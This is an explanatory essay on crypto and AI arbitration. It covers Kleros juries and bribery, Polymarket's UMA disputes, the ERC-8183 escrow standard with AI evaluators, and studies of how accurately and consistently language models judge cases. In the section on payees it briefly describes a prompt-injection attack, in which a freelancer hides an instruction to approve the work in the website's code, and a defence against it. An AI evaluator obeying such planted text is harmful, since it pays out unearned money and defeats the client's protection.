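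Kleros's appeals are a better defence. Suppose that two jurors take the bribe, one votes honestly, and a later panel reverses the ruling. The honest juror collects $70, made up of all $30 in fees and the other two jurors' deposits. The bribed jurors end up with $11 each. A juror who expects the reversal would want a bribe of more than $90 to vote for the client. Lesaege and colleagues call this the "lone voice of reason" effect.

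Appeals depend on jurors trusting the last panel, and Buterin saw the danger in that. If jurors expect an attacker to corrupt a later round by actually paying everyone in it, they have reason to side with him from the start. Paying 31 jurors $31 each would cost $961, which is too much for a dispute over $500 but could be worthwhile in one over $500,000, unless the court also demanded much larger deposits. Buterin preferred large deposits, which raise the sum an attacker must have available but do not stop the attack.

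Both sides can also offer bribes. *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars* notes that, unlike in a normal auction, the winner pays nothing and the loser pays the voters. A party confident of outbidding the other can therefore promise large bribes at little expected cost.

Kleros tested this kind of bribe in a pilot called Doges on Trial. Abeer Sharma, a member of the Kleros cooperative, says in *Kleros* that the game theory has been shown to work against bribery. But a pilot run by the designers is weak evidence of how jurors would behave with a large sum at stake.

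### Do jurors seek justice or guess the majority?

Sharma was answering *Kleros*, a 2022 post by Jinzhe Tan, a doctoral student at the Université de Montréal. Tan objects that such a system can go wrong without any attacker. A juror earns money by predicting the other jurors' answers, and the most likely answer may be the simplest one rather than the right one. Tan compares this to a rumour among schoolchildren that the answer to a hard multiple-choice question is usually C. The rumour is false and harmless in an exam, but it would come true among Kleros jurors because everyone who followed it would get paid.

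In the website case, the client might submit a screenshot of a broken page, and the freelancer might submit a long server log showing that the page worked on delivery. A juror who studies the log may realise that the freelancer is right but expect the other two jurors to look only at the screenshot. He would then expect to earn the fee by voting for the client.

Sharma replies that jurors publish their analyses and argue about cases in Telegram groups, so the juror who understood the log could explain it to the others. He could also appeal. The final panel decides which jurors get paid, so it is risky to go along with a mistake that a later panel might correct.

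These are good answers, but they don't fit well with the rest of the design. Sharma himself lists independent thinking among the conditions for a crowd to outperform experts, and a chat group makes it easier for jurors to collude or follow its most confident member. For much the same reason, Lesaege and colleagues wanted to penalise jurors who reveal their votes early. Appeals may not help the freelancer either. Under the General Court's policy, jurors who lack the skills to judge a case should uphold the lower court's ruling unless they see evidence of an attack, so an honest mistake by the specialists about a server log will probably stand.

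Sharma also complains that critics have produced little evidence of unjust verdicts, even though Kleros had by then resolved 1,365 disputes with 779 jurors. That is a fair challenge to Tan, but the number of cases doesn't show whether the verdicts were just, because jurors who earn money by agreeing will mostly agree whether or not they are right. Having independent experts decide a sample of the same cases would be more informative. Tan suggests an experiment in which two groups judge the same dispute, but only one group's version contains an obvious and unjust answer for jurors to converge on. Sharma calls this a good suggestion.

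He argues more convincingly that critics hold Kleros to an ideal that judges and arbitrators, who have biases and financial interests of their own, do not meet either. Kleros may be good enough for someone owed $200 by a client on another continent, if the evidence is simple and nobody has much reason to bribe the jurors.

### Polymarket and the suit

Much larger sums depend on a related system called UMA. Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events such as elections and football matches, uses this protocol to report the outcomes to its smart contracts. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) describes UMA and tests language models on the disputes.

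Anyone can propose an outcome to UMA by posting a bond, money they stand to lose if they are wrong. If nobody challenges the proposal within a set period, it becomes final. A challenge can lead to a vote among holders of UMA's token, where those who have staked more have more weight. Unlike Kleros, UMA does not draw a random panel.

This is cheap because votes are rare. Wen and colleagues found 558 disputed events among 140,582 on Polymarket by late October 2025, or about 0.4%. But an unchallenged proposal can still be false, because somebody has to notice the error and think it worth risking money to correct. The disputed events were also large, with a combined trading volume of $972 million, although that figure counts the same dollar each time it changes hands.

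One prediction market let traders bet on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit between May 22 and June 30, 2025. Its trading volume exceeded $200 million. Zelensky came to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Some traders called this a suit, while others objected that he wore no tie or that the pieces did not match. People proposed and challenged both answers, and UMA's token holders eventually voted "No". Traders who had bet on "Yes" complained that a few large holders had too much power, but UMA's co-founder Hart Lambur denied that anyone had manipulated the vote.

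The voters had to decide what "suit" meant. Better evidence would not have helped, because everyone could see what Zelensky was wearing. Each voter had reason to choose the meaning they expected the others to choose, and a few large token holders can settle such a question just by making their view known, without bribing anyone. A holder who had also bet on the market would be voting on the outcome of their own bet.

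Similar disputes have continued. In June 2026, a $345 million Polymarket market on peace with Iran stalled over whether an interim agreement counted as "permanent" (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*). A lawsuit the following month alleged that Polymarket's way of settling bets is open to manipulation (Vigna, 2026, *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines*). In December, traders twice challenged a proposed "Yes" in a market on bitcoin wallets attributed to the currency's inventor (EconoTimes, *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review*).

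### Kleros in practice and in a Mexican court

Kleros has mostly handled smaller matters. Kyriakides and colleagues write that it launched in 2018 with simple disputes over escrow and digital services. It later took on content moderation, disputes within blockchain organisations, and curated lists, where jurors decide whether a token or a service provider meets the criteria for inclusion. Many users reach Kleros through another platform that refers disputes to it, and may know little about PNK or Schelling points. In 2024 its chief executive presented it at a United Nations webinar on consumer disputes. His slides, *Kleros and Decentralized Justice* (Ast, 2024), distinguish simple, objective disputes from complex, subjective ones and suggest that AI is better at solving some of them.

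A Kleros ruling takes effect automatically only if a smart contract already holds the disputed assets. If the dispute is over a house, someone has to go to court to enforce the ruling. This happened in Mexico, in a dispute between a landlord and a tenant. Their lease, signed in September 2020, appointed a human arbitrator but required him to refer the substance of any dispute to Kleros and incorporate its answer into his award.

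The arbitrator sent the case to Kleros on November 3, 2020, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Arbitration Tech Toolbox*. Three jurors had decided it by November 23, and he signed an award four days later. The landlord won and applied to a court, which granted enforcement on May 28, 2021. The court first checked that neither the clause nor the procedure broke any law, according to Virues's *How to Enforce Blockchain Dispute Resolution in Court?* on Kleros's own blog.

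The case is weaker evidence of legal recognition for crowd arbitration than supporters suggest, because the court enforced an award signed by a human arbitrator, and the part containing the decision did not mention Kleros. Sharma, commenting under the Wolters Kluwer article, assumes that the tenant did not resist enforcement and points out that courts tend to approve uncontested awards almost automatically. Nobody knows whether the judge would have enforced the award if the tenant had objected to letting three anonymous token holders decide the case.

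The arrangement has nevertheless become a model for a hybrid service that Kleros now offers, in which an arbitrator oversees the case, has a jury decide the substance and issues the award under English arbitration law. Wolters Kluwer's *Decentralised Justice and the New York Convention* argues that such hybrids are a credible way to make these rulings enforceable under that convention, the main treaty on foreign arbitral awards.

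A hybrid lets the winner have a sheriff enforce the decision, but it can also make the jury's decision harder to challenge. *Arbitration Tech Toolbox* warns that judges may examine only the arbitrator's award and rely on the arbitrator to ensure that the Kleros procedure was fair to the parties. A tenant who suspected that one person had held two of the three jury seats, or that the landlord had promised the jurors money, would first have to persuade the judge to examine what happened at Kleros.

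## How does an escrow judged by AI release money?

*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes a smart contract that holds the payment for a job and, like Kleros, pays out on a verdict. It was proposed as an Ethereum standard in February 2026 and was still a draft in November. A single evaluator replaces the jury used in Kleros, and only the evaluator can release the money to the person who did the work.

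The contract identifies the evaluator only by an address, which belongs to a wallet or another contract on the blockchain. The address doesn't show whether an AI is behind it. Critics in the *ERC-8183* thread on Ethereum Magicians, a forum where developers discuss proposed standards, complained that the draft is titled "Agentic Commerce" although nothing in it is specific to AI agents. Because the freelancer with the $500 website job agrees to an address rather than a model, whoever controls the address can usually switch the model or rewrite its instructions after she has started work.

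### Who can move a job forward

The client creates the job by entering a description, a deadline and an evaluator, and names the freelancer then or later. The job starts as open and can move through the other states as follows.

| State | Where the $500 is | Who can change the state |
|---|---|---|
| Open | With the client | The client can fund the job or cancel it |
| Funded | In the contract | The freelancer can submit work; the evaluator can reject the job; after the deadline, anyone can trigger a refund |
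| Submitted | In the contract | The evaluator can approve or reject the work; after the deadline, anyone can trigger a refund |
| Completed | With the freelancer, minus fees | Nobody |
| Rejected | With the client | Nobody |
| Expired | With the client | Nobody |

The client cannot withdraw the money once the job is funded. Crapis and colleagues chose this rule to protect a freelancer who has begun work. It protects her only partly, because the evaluator can reject the job before she delivers anything, and the client may also be the evaluator. One forum participant asked why a satisfied client could not release the money. Under the draft, only a client who is also the evaluator can release it, and that client can also reject good work and take the money back.

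Short deadlines are another risk. The code published with the draft accepts any deadline more than five minutes away. A developer in the *ERC-8183* thread suggested that wallets refuse to fund a job that expires within a day. The code also omits a check described in the draft, which rejects a deposit if the price differs from the one the client expected. Without that check, a freelancer could raise the price just before the client pays, up to the amount the client has authorised.

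### Three endings for the $500 job

If all goes well, the freelancer submits the website before the deadline. The contract receives only a 32-byte reference to it, such as a hash of the files, so the evaluator must fetch the site and compare it with the job description. An AI evaluator might open the two pages in a browser, find that they work and approve the job. The contract then pays the freelancer immediately. The published code deducts a platform fee and an evaluator's fee from the payment, so with fees of 1% each the freelancer would receive $490.

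The evaluator earns its fee only when it approves. A rejection takes just as much work but pays nothing, which gives the evaluator a reason to favour the freelancer. A participant in the *ERC-8183* thread argued for this reason that evaluators should charge for both outcomes, and in the same thread the developers of one implementation later announced a fixed fee per evaluation.

If its browser times out, the evaluator may wrongly conclude that the pages are broken and reject the work. The contract then returns the full $500 to the client, who may also have the finished website. The evaluator can attach a hash of its reasons but doesn't have to, and the draft provides no way to appeal.

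In April 2026, the fail-safe of an automated evaluator called Agent Health Monitor rejected a job on a test network after an error. The job had a budget of one test dollar. The evaluator's developer explained in the *ERC-8183* thread that it had failed to read the provider's address and looked up an empty one, which caused the error. The developer wrote that the rejection was "not a genuine evaluation result", fixed the fault and tried again, but the contract had already closed the job.

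The repaired evaluator would also have rejected the job, because it gave the provider's wallet 58 points out of 100. That score reflects the wallet's finances and its past behaviour on the blockchain. In a later test job the same provider again scored 58, but the evaluator approved payment. Its developer reasoned in the *ERC-8183* thread that a wallet's lack of history is not evidence against its owner. That is sensible, but neither result depended on what the provider had delivered.

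One defence of final rejections, made in the *ERC-8183* thread, is that a freelancer can revise her work as often as she likes before submitting it, and that by submitting it she commits to it as her best effort. This addresses the case of a freelancer who submits poor work too early, but not one whose good work the evaluator has misjudged. Alkahest, an existing escrow system, has no rejected state and lets a freelancer try again until the deadline.

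In the third ending, the evaluator never answers. The $500 stays in the contract until the deadline, after which anyone can trigger a refund to the client. The freelancer gets nothing, even if the site is perfect and the client has no complaint.

*SoK: Decentralized Agent Economic Infrastructure* (2026), which tested the escrow on a local simulation of Ethereum, found that the evaluator could still approve payment after the deadline if nobody had claimed the refund. The outcome then depends on whose transaction gets through first, and the client can claim the refund as soon as the deadline passes. The project's own repository, *base contracts* (2026), now gives the evaluator an extra hour for submitted work, which is enough for a slow evaluator but not for one that has gone offline.

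If the escrow refunds the client by default, the client loses money only if the evaluator approves bad work, while the freelancer loses if the evaluator rejects good work, breaks down or never reviews the work. This default makes sense when the freelancer has delivered nothing, but it is much harder to justify once she has submitted the work and is waiting for the evaluator.

The standard gives evaluators no way to abstain when they cannot tell whether the work is good. When developers discussed adding this option, the developer of Agent Health Monitor argued that the next evaluator might abstain too, and that evaluators would have less reason to improve their methods. The other developers agreed to leave the standard unchanged. An evaluator that gives no verdict still in effect decides for the client, who gets a refund.

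An evaluator's silence is easier to deal with when a computer can check the work exactly, which is not possible for the website job. In the *SoK* tests, providers had to compute the hash of a document, and a contract acting as evaluator repeated the calculation. One version let the provider trigger the check herself, so she did not have to wait for an operator.

### Circle's escrow application

Circle, the company that issues the digital dollar USDC, has published a sample application in which an AI model judges a freelancer's work. AI Engineer's *Automating Escrow with USDC and AI* (2025), an account of a talk by Circle's Corey Cooper, follows a $10 job for an advertising image. The business uploads its agreement with the freelancer, and an OpenAI model extracts the price and the list of tasks. The business checks these and approves the listing. The application then fills in a ready-made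 escrow contract, and the business deposits the money. When the freelancer uploads the image, a vision model scores it against the agreed criteria. If the score is high enough, the AI agent's wallet triggers payment from the contract.

The client therefore gives approval before the work begins, and nobody has to approve the payment itself. For real use, Cooper recommended that the AI list the payments it considers ready and explain why, and that a person make the final decision. He called the application a prototype that nobody should put into production, and gave no figures for its accuracy. When an audience member asked how much effort the AI saves if a person still has to read the agreement to check what it extracted, Cooper had no measurement to give.

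The contract code in Circle's *How to Build a Payments App with Instant, Low-Cost Payouts* (2025) lets only the AI agent's wallet release the money to the freelancer or return it to the client. The code sets no deadline, so if the agent stops working, neither the client nor the freelancer can get the money until the operator repairs it. Under ERC-8183, only the freelancer loses out when the evaluator fails to respond.

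The documentation for Arc, Circle's blockchain, describes a newer version that follows the same steps but uses a contract called Refund Protocol. CryptoSlate's *Circle introduces Refund Protocol to enable dispute resolution in stablecoin payments* reports that an arbiter can lock a payment for a set period and authorise refunds, but only to addresses fixed in advance.

### Choosing a payee and controlling the wallet

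An AI that can only choose between two payees can do limited damage. If the evaluator in the website job makes a mistake, the $500 goes to the wrong side but not to a stranger. An AI that controls the wallet could send everything in it to anyone, so a marketplace that kept the deposits for 1,000 such jobs in one wallet could lose $500,000 through a single error.

People will try to trick the evaluator. A freelancer could hide an instruction to approve the work in the website's code. ThoughtProof, a company that builds AI evaluators, marks off the submitted text so that the model is less likely to treat it as instructions, according to its posts in the *ERC-8183* thread. If the trick still works, a contract with two fixed payees limits the freelancer's gain to the price of the job.

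However, fixed payees do not prevent collusion. A freelancer who secretly controls the evaluator can submit an empty page, approve it and collect the $500. A participant in the *ERC-8183* thread pointed out that the blockchain would record this as an ordinary completed job.

Someone other than the evaluator may also control the money. In the code published with ERC-8183, an administrator can replace the contract's program while it holds deposits, and can raise the total fees to as much as 100% of the payment. The client can also attach a hook, a separate contract that runs before and after each step. A faulty or malicious hook can block the evaluator's approval until the deadline, but it cannot block the refund to the client. The published code therefore accepts only hooks that the administrator has approved.

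In Circle's application, the operator's server creates wallets for the client and the freelancer and holds the credentials for moving money out of them. Even if the contract pays the freelancer correctly, she depends on the operator until she transfers the money to a wallet she controls.

### Bonds, random assignment, reviewers and waiting periods

Several developers have proposed remedies that leave the core standard unchanged. One of them, Demsys, built a register in which evaluators deposit tokens as a bond and then wait at least a day before they can receive work. Demsys explained in the *ERC-8183* thread that its contract can choose an evaluator for each job at random, with larger deposits raising the chance of selection, as in Kleros. An evaluator that makes a provably wrong decision can lose its bond.

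A compulsory draw would stop the client from appointing a friendly evaluator, but the freelancer could still register one of her own and hope the contract picks it. An evaluator with 10% of the bonded tokens would judge about a tenth of her jobs. A contract can check that the freelancer and the evaluator have different addresses, but not that they are different people. *SoK: Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce* (2026) also warns that an attacker could bribe the evaluator outside the system or insert a malicious one during assignment.

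A bond deters cheating only if the evaluator would lose more than it could gain, and only if somebody can show that the evaluator was wrong. Showing this is easy with a false hash but hard with a disputed web page. Taking the bond doesn't reopen the job, so the freelancer remains unpaid unless the system compensates her separately.

Little is known yet about how well Demsys's bonds work. When Demsys introduced the register, it acknowledged that it controlled both evaluators. Outside evaluators joined later, but they staked test tokens that Demsys gave them for free. Demsys then switched staking off before an external audit, and in August 2026 it wrote in the *ERC-8183* thread that it was rescheduling the audit.

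Using several reviewers reduces the dependence on one model, and GenLayer and the Internet Court take this further with panels of AI judges. But the outcome depends heavily on the rule for combining their votes. In a test that ThoughtProof described in the *ERC-8183* thread, two of three models approved a piece of work and the third found too little evidence. The agreement score was 0.667, below the required 0.700, so the evaluator rejected the work.

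With three models, that threshold requires all three to agree. If each model wrongly rejected 5% of good websites, independently of the others, a unanimity rule would reject about 14% of them, while a majority rule would reject less than 1%. ThoughtProof later set a higher threshold for rejection than for approval, because a rejection is final. But if a case meets neither threshold, the job presumably expires and the client still gets the refund.

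Some proposals add a second decision. In AgentBond, which its developer presented in the *ERC-8183* thread, three reviewers can examine a disputed job and two of them decide it. The provider must also post a bond, which goes to the client if the provider fails to do the work. A similar system called Idios requires bonds from its arbitrators too. Its developer wrote in the same thread that far fewer disputes arose when providers had money at risk, but later conceded that the deployment was too small to measure this. A freelancer who needs the $500 because she has no savings may be unable to post a bond. If she does post one and too few of the Idios arbitrators vote, she gets her bond back but not her pay.

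The operator of Sentinel, a service that rates AI agents, proposed a simpler protection against an evaluator that goes offline. The evaluator would post its verdict to a separate contract, and anyone, including the freelancer, could then carry out the verdict. The evaluator would not need to be online when the payment is made, but it would still have to reach a verdict before the deadline.

Waiting periods help when the client stops responding. *BNBAgent SDK*, BNB Chain's toolkit for building AI agents on its blockchain, gives the client a set period to object after the work is submitted. If the client doesn't object, the work counts as approved and anyone can trigger the payment. An earlier version sent disputes to UMA, the voting system that Polymarket uses, but a group of approved voters now handles them.

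The freelancer's position is much weaker once the client objects. The documentation describes only two ways a disputed job can end, and both return the money to the client. Either enough voters reject the work, or too few do and the job expires. The waiting period therefore protects the freelancer from a client who forgets to approve her work, but not from one who objects to it in bad faith.

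## How accurate and consistent are AI judges?

When an AI evaluator controls an escrow contract, its mistakes can send money to the wrong party, and the freelancer may have no way to appeal. The evaluator could get her $500 website dispute wrong in four ways. It could misread the law, for instance by treating a target date in the contract as a strict deadline. It could get the facts wrong, for instance by concluding that two working pages were broken. It could be inconsistent, so that she loses a case she would have won if the operator had run the model a minute later or used last month's version. Or it could be biased, deciding close cases for clients more often than the evidence warrants.

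A lawyer can spot a misread contract in a single decision, and a server log can disprove a finding of fact. But someone has to run the same case again to detect inconsistency, and compare many cases to detect bias.

### GPT against federal judges

The most direct comparisons of AI and human judges come from Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago, who gave language models two exercises that other researchers had designed for real judges. The first is a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn published its results in 2016, according to University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*. The exercise has four versions, because the file portrays the defendant either sympathetically or unsympathetically, and the lower court's decision either follows or departs from precedent, the earlier rulings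 that courts are expected to respect.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, found that OpenAI's GPT-4o followed precedent closely and ignored sympathy, as judges in theory should. Law students had done much the same in the same exercise, but the 31 US federal judges who took part were swayed by sympathy and not by precedent. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges, but none worked. The sample of judges was small, with only about eight for each of the four versions of the exercise.

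Posner and Saran published the second experiment in early 2026 as *Silicon Formalism*. In the case, a driver gives a friend a lift and injures him in an accident. The participant plays a judge in Wyoming or South Dakota and decides whether Kansas or Nebraska law governs the claim. The experiment varies whether the judge must choose between the two laws by a fixed rule or a flexible standard, where the accident happened, and how sympathetic the parties are. GPT-5 chose the legally correct answer every time, while 61 federal judges did so 52% of the time, according to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also made no errors.

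With two possible answers, 52% is about what random guessing would produce. But Posner and Saran count every departure from the law as an error, and they acknowledge that a judge applying a flexible standard may deliberately depart from its surface reading. Federal judges also normally have clerks to research technical questions like this one, and the original study may have been in GPT-5's training data. Still, discretion does not explain all of the judges' departures. In a lecture described in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner said that the judges had occasionally made factual or legal mistakes, whereas the AI models had made none.

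The experiment is good evidence that models from late 2025 could apply a known legal doctrine to agreed facts. It is much weaker evidence of how they would handle the website dispute, where the two sides disagree about what happened.

### Should a judge depart from the rule?

Posner and Saran do not conclude that AI makes the better judge. Their first paper, as quoted by Cynthia Norton, a federal bankruptcy judge in Missouri, argues that "the apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength", because a human can set a rule aside when it would lead to a bad result. Suppose the website contract rules out payment for work delivered after midnight, and the freelancer uploads a perfect site ten minutes late. If the delay did the client no harm, many people would want a judge who looked for a way to get her paid.

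The same paper argues that GPT-4o must be a worse judge than the professionals because it decided like the students. This assumes that experience makes judges better at everything they do. Experienced judges may have learned when mercy is right, or they may have learned that nobody checks their decisions and so feel free to favour people they like. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, because a sympathetic defendant would do better under either one.

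The main reply is that parties want predictability. Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025), in *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It*, list "predictable" first among the selling points of their arbitration system, Arbitrus. The point is sound, even though they have a product to sell. If the client and the freelancer can both foresee the ruling, they can settle without paying for one, and the freelancer knows before she starts that a midnight deadline will be enforced as written.

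The value of predictability depends on who wrote the rule. Two companies that negotiated a deadline have little reason to complain if an adjudicator enforces it. A freelancer who clicked "accept" on a marketplace's standard terms may have a greater need for a judge who can soften them, and a strict reading usually helps whoever drafted them.

Other research suggests that this strictness is common among language models. In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. The models followed the rules more rigidly than people did, and their answers varied far less. Posner thinks this is because the models learn from published opinions, in which judges give formal legal reasons and leave out whatever else influenced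 them.

Many contracts have no precise rule to apply. A contract may require that the website "work" without defining the word. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes how a model can settle on one meaning of such a term when several are legitimate. Human judges do this too, but through procedures that let others see and contest the choice. If a model takes "works" to mean "loads without an error message", that definition decides the case even though no court, legislature or contracting party chose it. The parties can avoid some of this ambiguity by specifying in the contract which browser the pages must load in and what each button must do.

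### An entrance exam for appeal judges

Writing a judgment is harder than choosing which state's law applies, because the writer has to find the relevant provisions and connect them to the facts. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave three models the 2025 qualifying examination for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. The models had the same time limits as the human candidates but, unlike them, could search legislation, commentary and past rulings. The official examiners marked the models' papers.

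The first part had 50 multiple-choice questions, worth 100 points in total. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 74, and Bielik, a much smaller Polish model, scored 70. Claude 4 Sonnet scored only 40, mainly because request limits left it time to answer just 30 questions, of which it got 20 right. Even the higher scores didn't impress the examiners, who thought a person with the same legal materials would have answered every question correctly.

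The models did much worse on the written judgment. To pass, a candidate needed at least 50 points out of 100 and no fundamental errors. GPT-4.1 scored 37, Claude 30 and Bielik 8. All three received zero out of 30 for their use of legal provisions, because they cited articles that did not apply or did not exist. GPT-4.1 also discussed a legal problem that the case did not contain. Claude reached a largely correct result but contradicted itself in its reasoning, so in a real dispute the right party might have won on grounds that would not survive an appeal.

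The models did better with simple facts. Before the exam, Karp and colleagues used 101 past cases to test whether the models could extract details such as filing dates, fees and the number of companies that had joined the case. GPT-4.1 was about 98% accurate. An AI adjudicator could already answer questions such as whether an appeal arrived on time well in 2025, if the documents stated the dates.

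The examiners were most worried by how professional the papers looked. GPT-4.1's judgment at first seemed legally valid even to them, but not when they read it closely. A freelancer without a lawyer would have had little chance of noticing its flaws.

Karp and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to mark the same three judgments, and gave it the official criteria and the correct legal analysis.

| Judgment written by | Examiners' score | GPT-4o's score |
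|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik | 8 | 85 |

GPT-4o gave each of the three papers 28 of the 30 points for legal provisions. An escrow evaluator does much the same job as an exam marker. If a contract had promised payment for any judgment that scored at least 50 points, GPT-4o would have approved payment for all three, while the examiners would have approved none.

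Other tests of AI grading have gone better. The University of Chicago Law School's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?* reports that when Posner had ChatGPT grade his students' contract law exams, its grades correlated highly with his own. But a high correlation only shows that two graders put the papers in a similar order. A grader can rank every paper correctly and still be far too generous, and an evaluator that decides whether to pay also needs to set the threshold correctly.

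The models tested on the Polish exam are now well behind the best available. *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds* (Toohey, 2026) describes a more recent Stanford study in which 16 law professors answered 40 questions about contract law, then compared answers without knowing which came from colleagues and which from AI. They preferred the AI's answer in 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons. Explaining contract law to a student differs from deciding a case, but the result makes it unlikely that a current model would still score zero for its use of the law. Giving a current model the Polish exam would test this directly.

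### Disputed facts on Polymarket

Polymarket's disputes often depend on events in the world, so an AI adjudicator has to find the evidence as well as interpret it. Wen and colleagues tested whether language models could reproduce the decisions of UMA's token holders in 259 disputed markets. They instructed five models to use only information available before UMA decided. Each model judged every market three times, and the majority answer counted.

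| Model | Agreed with UMA's outcome | Same answer in all three runs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Qwen Max | 89.2% | 96.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 88.0% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 71.4% | 86.1% |

The best three models come impressively close to matching UMA, given that these were disputed markets. But a model can agree with UMA without being accurate. In the market on Zelensky's suit, a model that answered "Yes" would count as wrong because the token holders had voted "No". If a few large holders pushed through a bad decision, a model would have to repeat it to score well.

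DeepSeek disagreed with UMA in 27 markets. A panel of independent experts could review those markets and judge how often DeepSeek was right, which would tell a trader more than the overall percentage. Scoring a crude rule, such as always answering "No", on the same markets would also provide a useful baseline. The time limit was only an instruction to the models, so a model that found a later report of the outcome could still have used it.

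The last column can be misleading on its own, as the two GPT-4o models show. The search version repeated its answers far more reliably than the ordinary one but agreed with UMA less often. An operator that advertised only consistency could make the weaker model look better.

### The same case twice

A language model usually generates text partly at random, so the same case file can produce different verdicts. Operators can reduce this randomness by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, but earlier models still did not always give the same answer. For *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) condensed 500 US appeals with split decisions into short summaries and asked three models which side should win. They asked each model each question 20 times, in identical words and at zero temperature.

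Claude 3.5 gave conflicting answers to 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o to 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 to 50.4%. These figures overstate the problem a little, because a question counted as unstable if even one of its 20 answers differed from the rest. Still, some parties would have won or lost by luck. A legal expert who read pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound analysis. The answers differed in the weight they gave to the same arguments.

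The three models agreed with the real courts between 46% and 54% of the time, which is close to chance. This is less bad than it sounds, because the judges themselves had split and the summaries were meant to give both sides equally strong arguments. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme compare the models to a Virginia judge who lost his post after tossing a coin to decide a custody case. Posner said in his lecture that if a case is close enough to come down to a coin toss, a person should do the tossing, because others can then dispute the result.

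All of these models are now obsolete, and newer ones repeat their answers more reliably, though not perfectly. *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, a 2026 study of legal document understanding, tested models on 30 items from ten contracts. When the test was repeated under unchanged conditions, Gemini 3.5 Flash produced 6 disagreements out of 90 in one set-up and 9 out of 90 in another. Across four set-ups with three runs each, it labelled 21 of the 30 items correctly every time. A small model, Qwen 3.5 4B, did so for 17 and gave two others the same wrong label every time, which a check for consistency alone would have counted as successes.

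Longer tasks leave more room for variation. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) reports a test in which one model listed the legal issues in the same set of judgments twice. The first list had 78 issues and the second had 83, but only 63 appeared in both. A tax-law expert compared the lists, so differences in wording alone did not count. In a system like the AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator, which lists the key issues before it drafts an award, an argument missing from the list might never be answered, so the parties' chance to comment on the list is important.

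Running a case several times and taking the majority verdict makes the result more repeatable, but it improves accuracy only if the model is usually right. Suppose a model judging a dispute between a freelancer and her client finds for the freelancer in 70% of runs. The majority of three independent runs will then favour her about 78% of the time, which makes an error less likely if she deserves to win and more likely if the client does.

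Repeating an identical question also doesn't show whether an AI judge's verdict depends on the wording. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) distinguishes stability across repeated runs from stability across different wordings of the question, and shows that an AI judge can gain one while losing the other. An operator could therefore make its system perfectly repeatable and still get verdicts that depend on how an employee phrased the instructions.

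In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on 138 insurance scenarios, such as whether a satellite navigation unit damaged in a car was a "car accessory". They put each scenario to the models in nine wordings, and slight changes in format could reverse the answer. The models' answers also correlated at best moderately with those of ordinary English speakers. Fourteen of the models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and the other was GPT-4, so the results are weak evidence about today's strongest systems. Still, a US appeals judge has already consulted AI on a similar question, whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy.

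Parties can also write their submissions to sway an AI judge. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) measured how much an advocate's skill affects the verdict in hard appeals.

### 99 complaints against a crypto exchange

Replacing a model can change more verdicts than rerunning it. Three members of the Kleros team, Federico Ast, William George and Robert Dean, describe a test of this in Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI*. They used 99 complaints by customers of Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange that sends some disputes to Kleros jurors. The complaints were about problems such as unauthorised withdrawals and failed transfers. Each model received the files, instructions and decision rules that the jurors had used.

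ChatGPT 5.5 found for the customer in three cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 14, which was closer to the jurors' total. The two models must therefore have disagreed in at least 11 cases. The team then ran the complaints through the next version of Claude, Opus 4.8, which reached the same decision as Opus 4.7 in 88 cases. Of the 11 decisions that changed, ten switched from favoring the customer to favoring the company. Upgrading to a newer model from the same supplier therefore changed about as many decisions as switching to a competitor might have.

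The agreement rate of 88.9% is weak evidence of consistency because the company won most cases under both versions, 86% under Opus 4.7 and 95% under Opus 4.8. Two judges who ruled for the company at random at those rates would still agree about 82% of the time. The customers' results show the change more clearly. Of the 14 customers who won under Opus 4.7, only four also won under Opus 4.8.

The article reports no repeat runs of the same version, so some of the 11 changes may be ordinary variation between runs. But chance is a poor explanation for ten of the 11 favouring the same side. If each change had been equally likely to favour either side, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 1% of the time.

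The models' reasoning suggests that they disagreed over the burden of proof, the rule that decides who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. One customer disputed a charge of about $60 on a card that had been dormant since 2022. The company, Lemon, produced no authentication records showing that the customer had made the payment. Opus 4.7 treated this as strong initial evidence of fraud and found for the customer. Opus 4.8 agreed that Lemon's defence was weak, but held that the customer still had to prove the claim and had not done so. Opus 4.8 also tended to read ambiguous contract terms in the company's favour.

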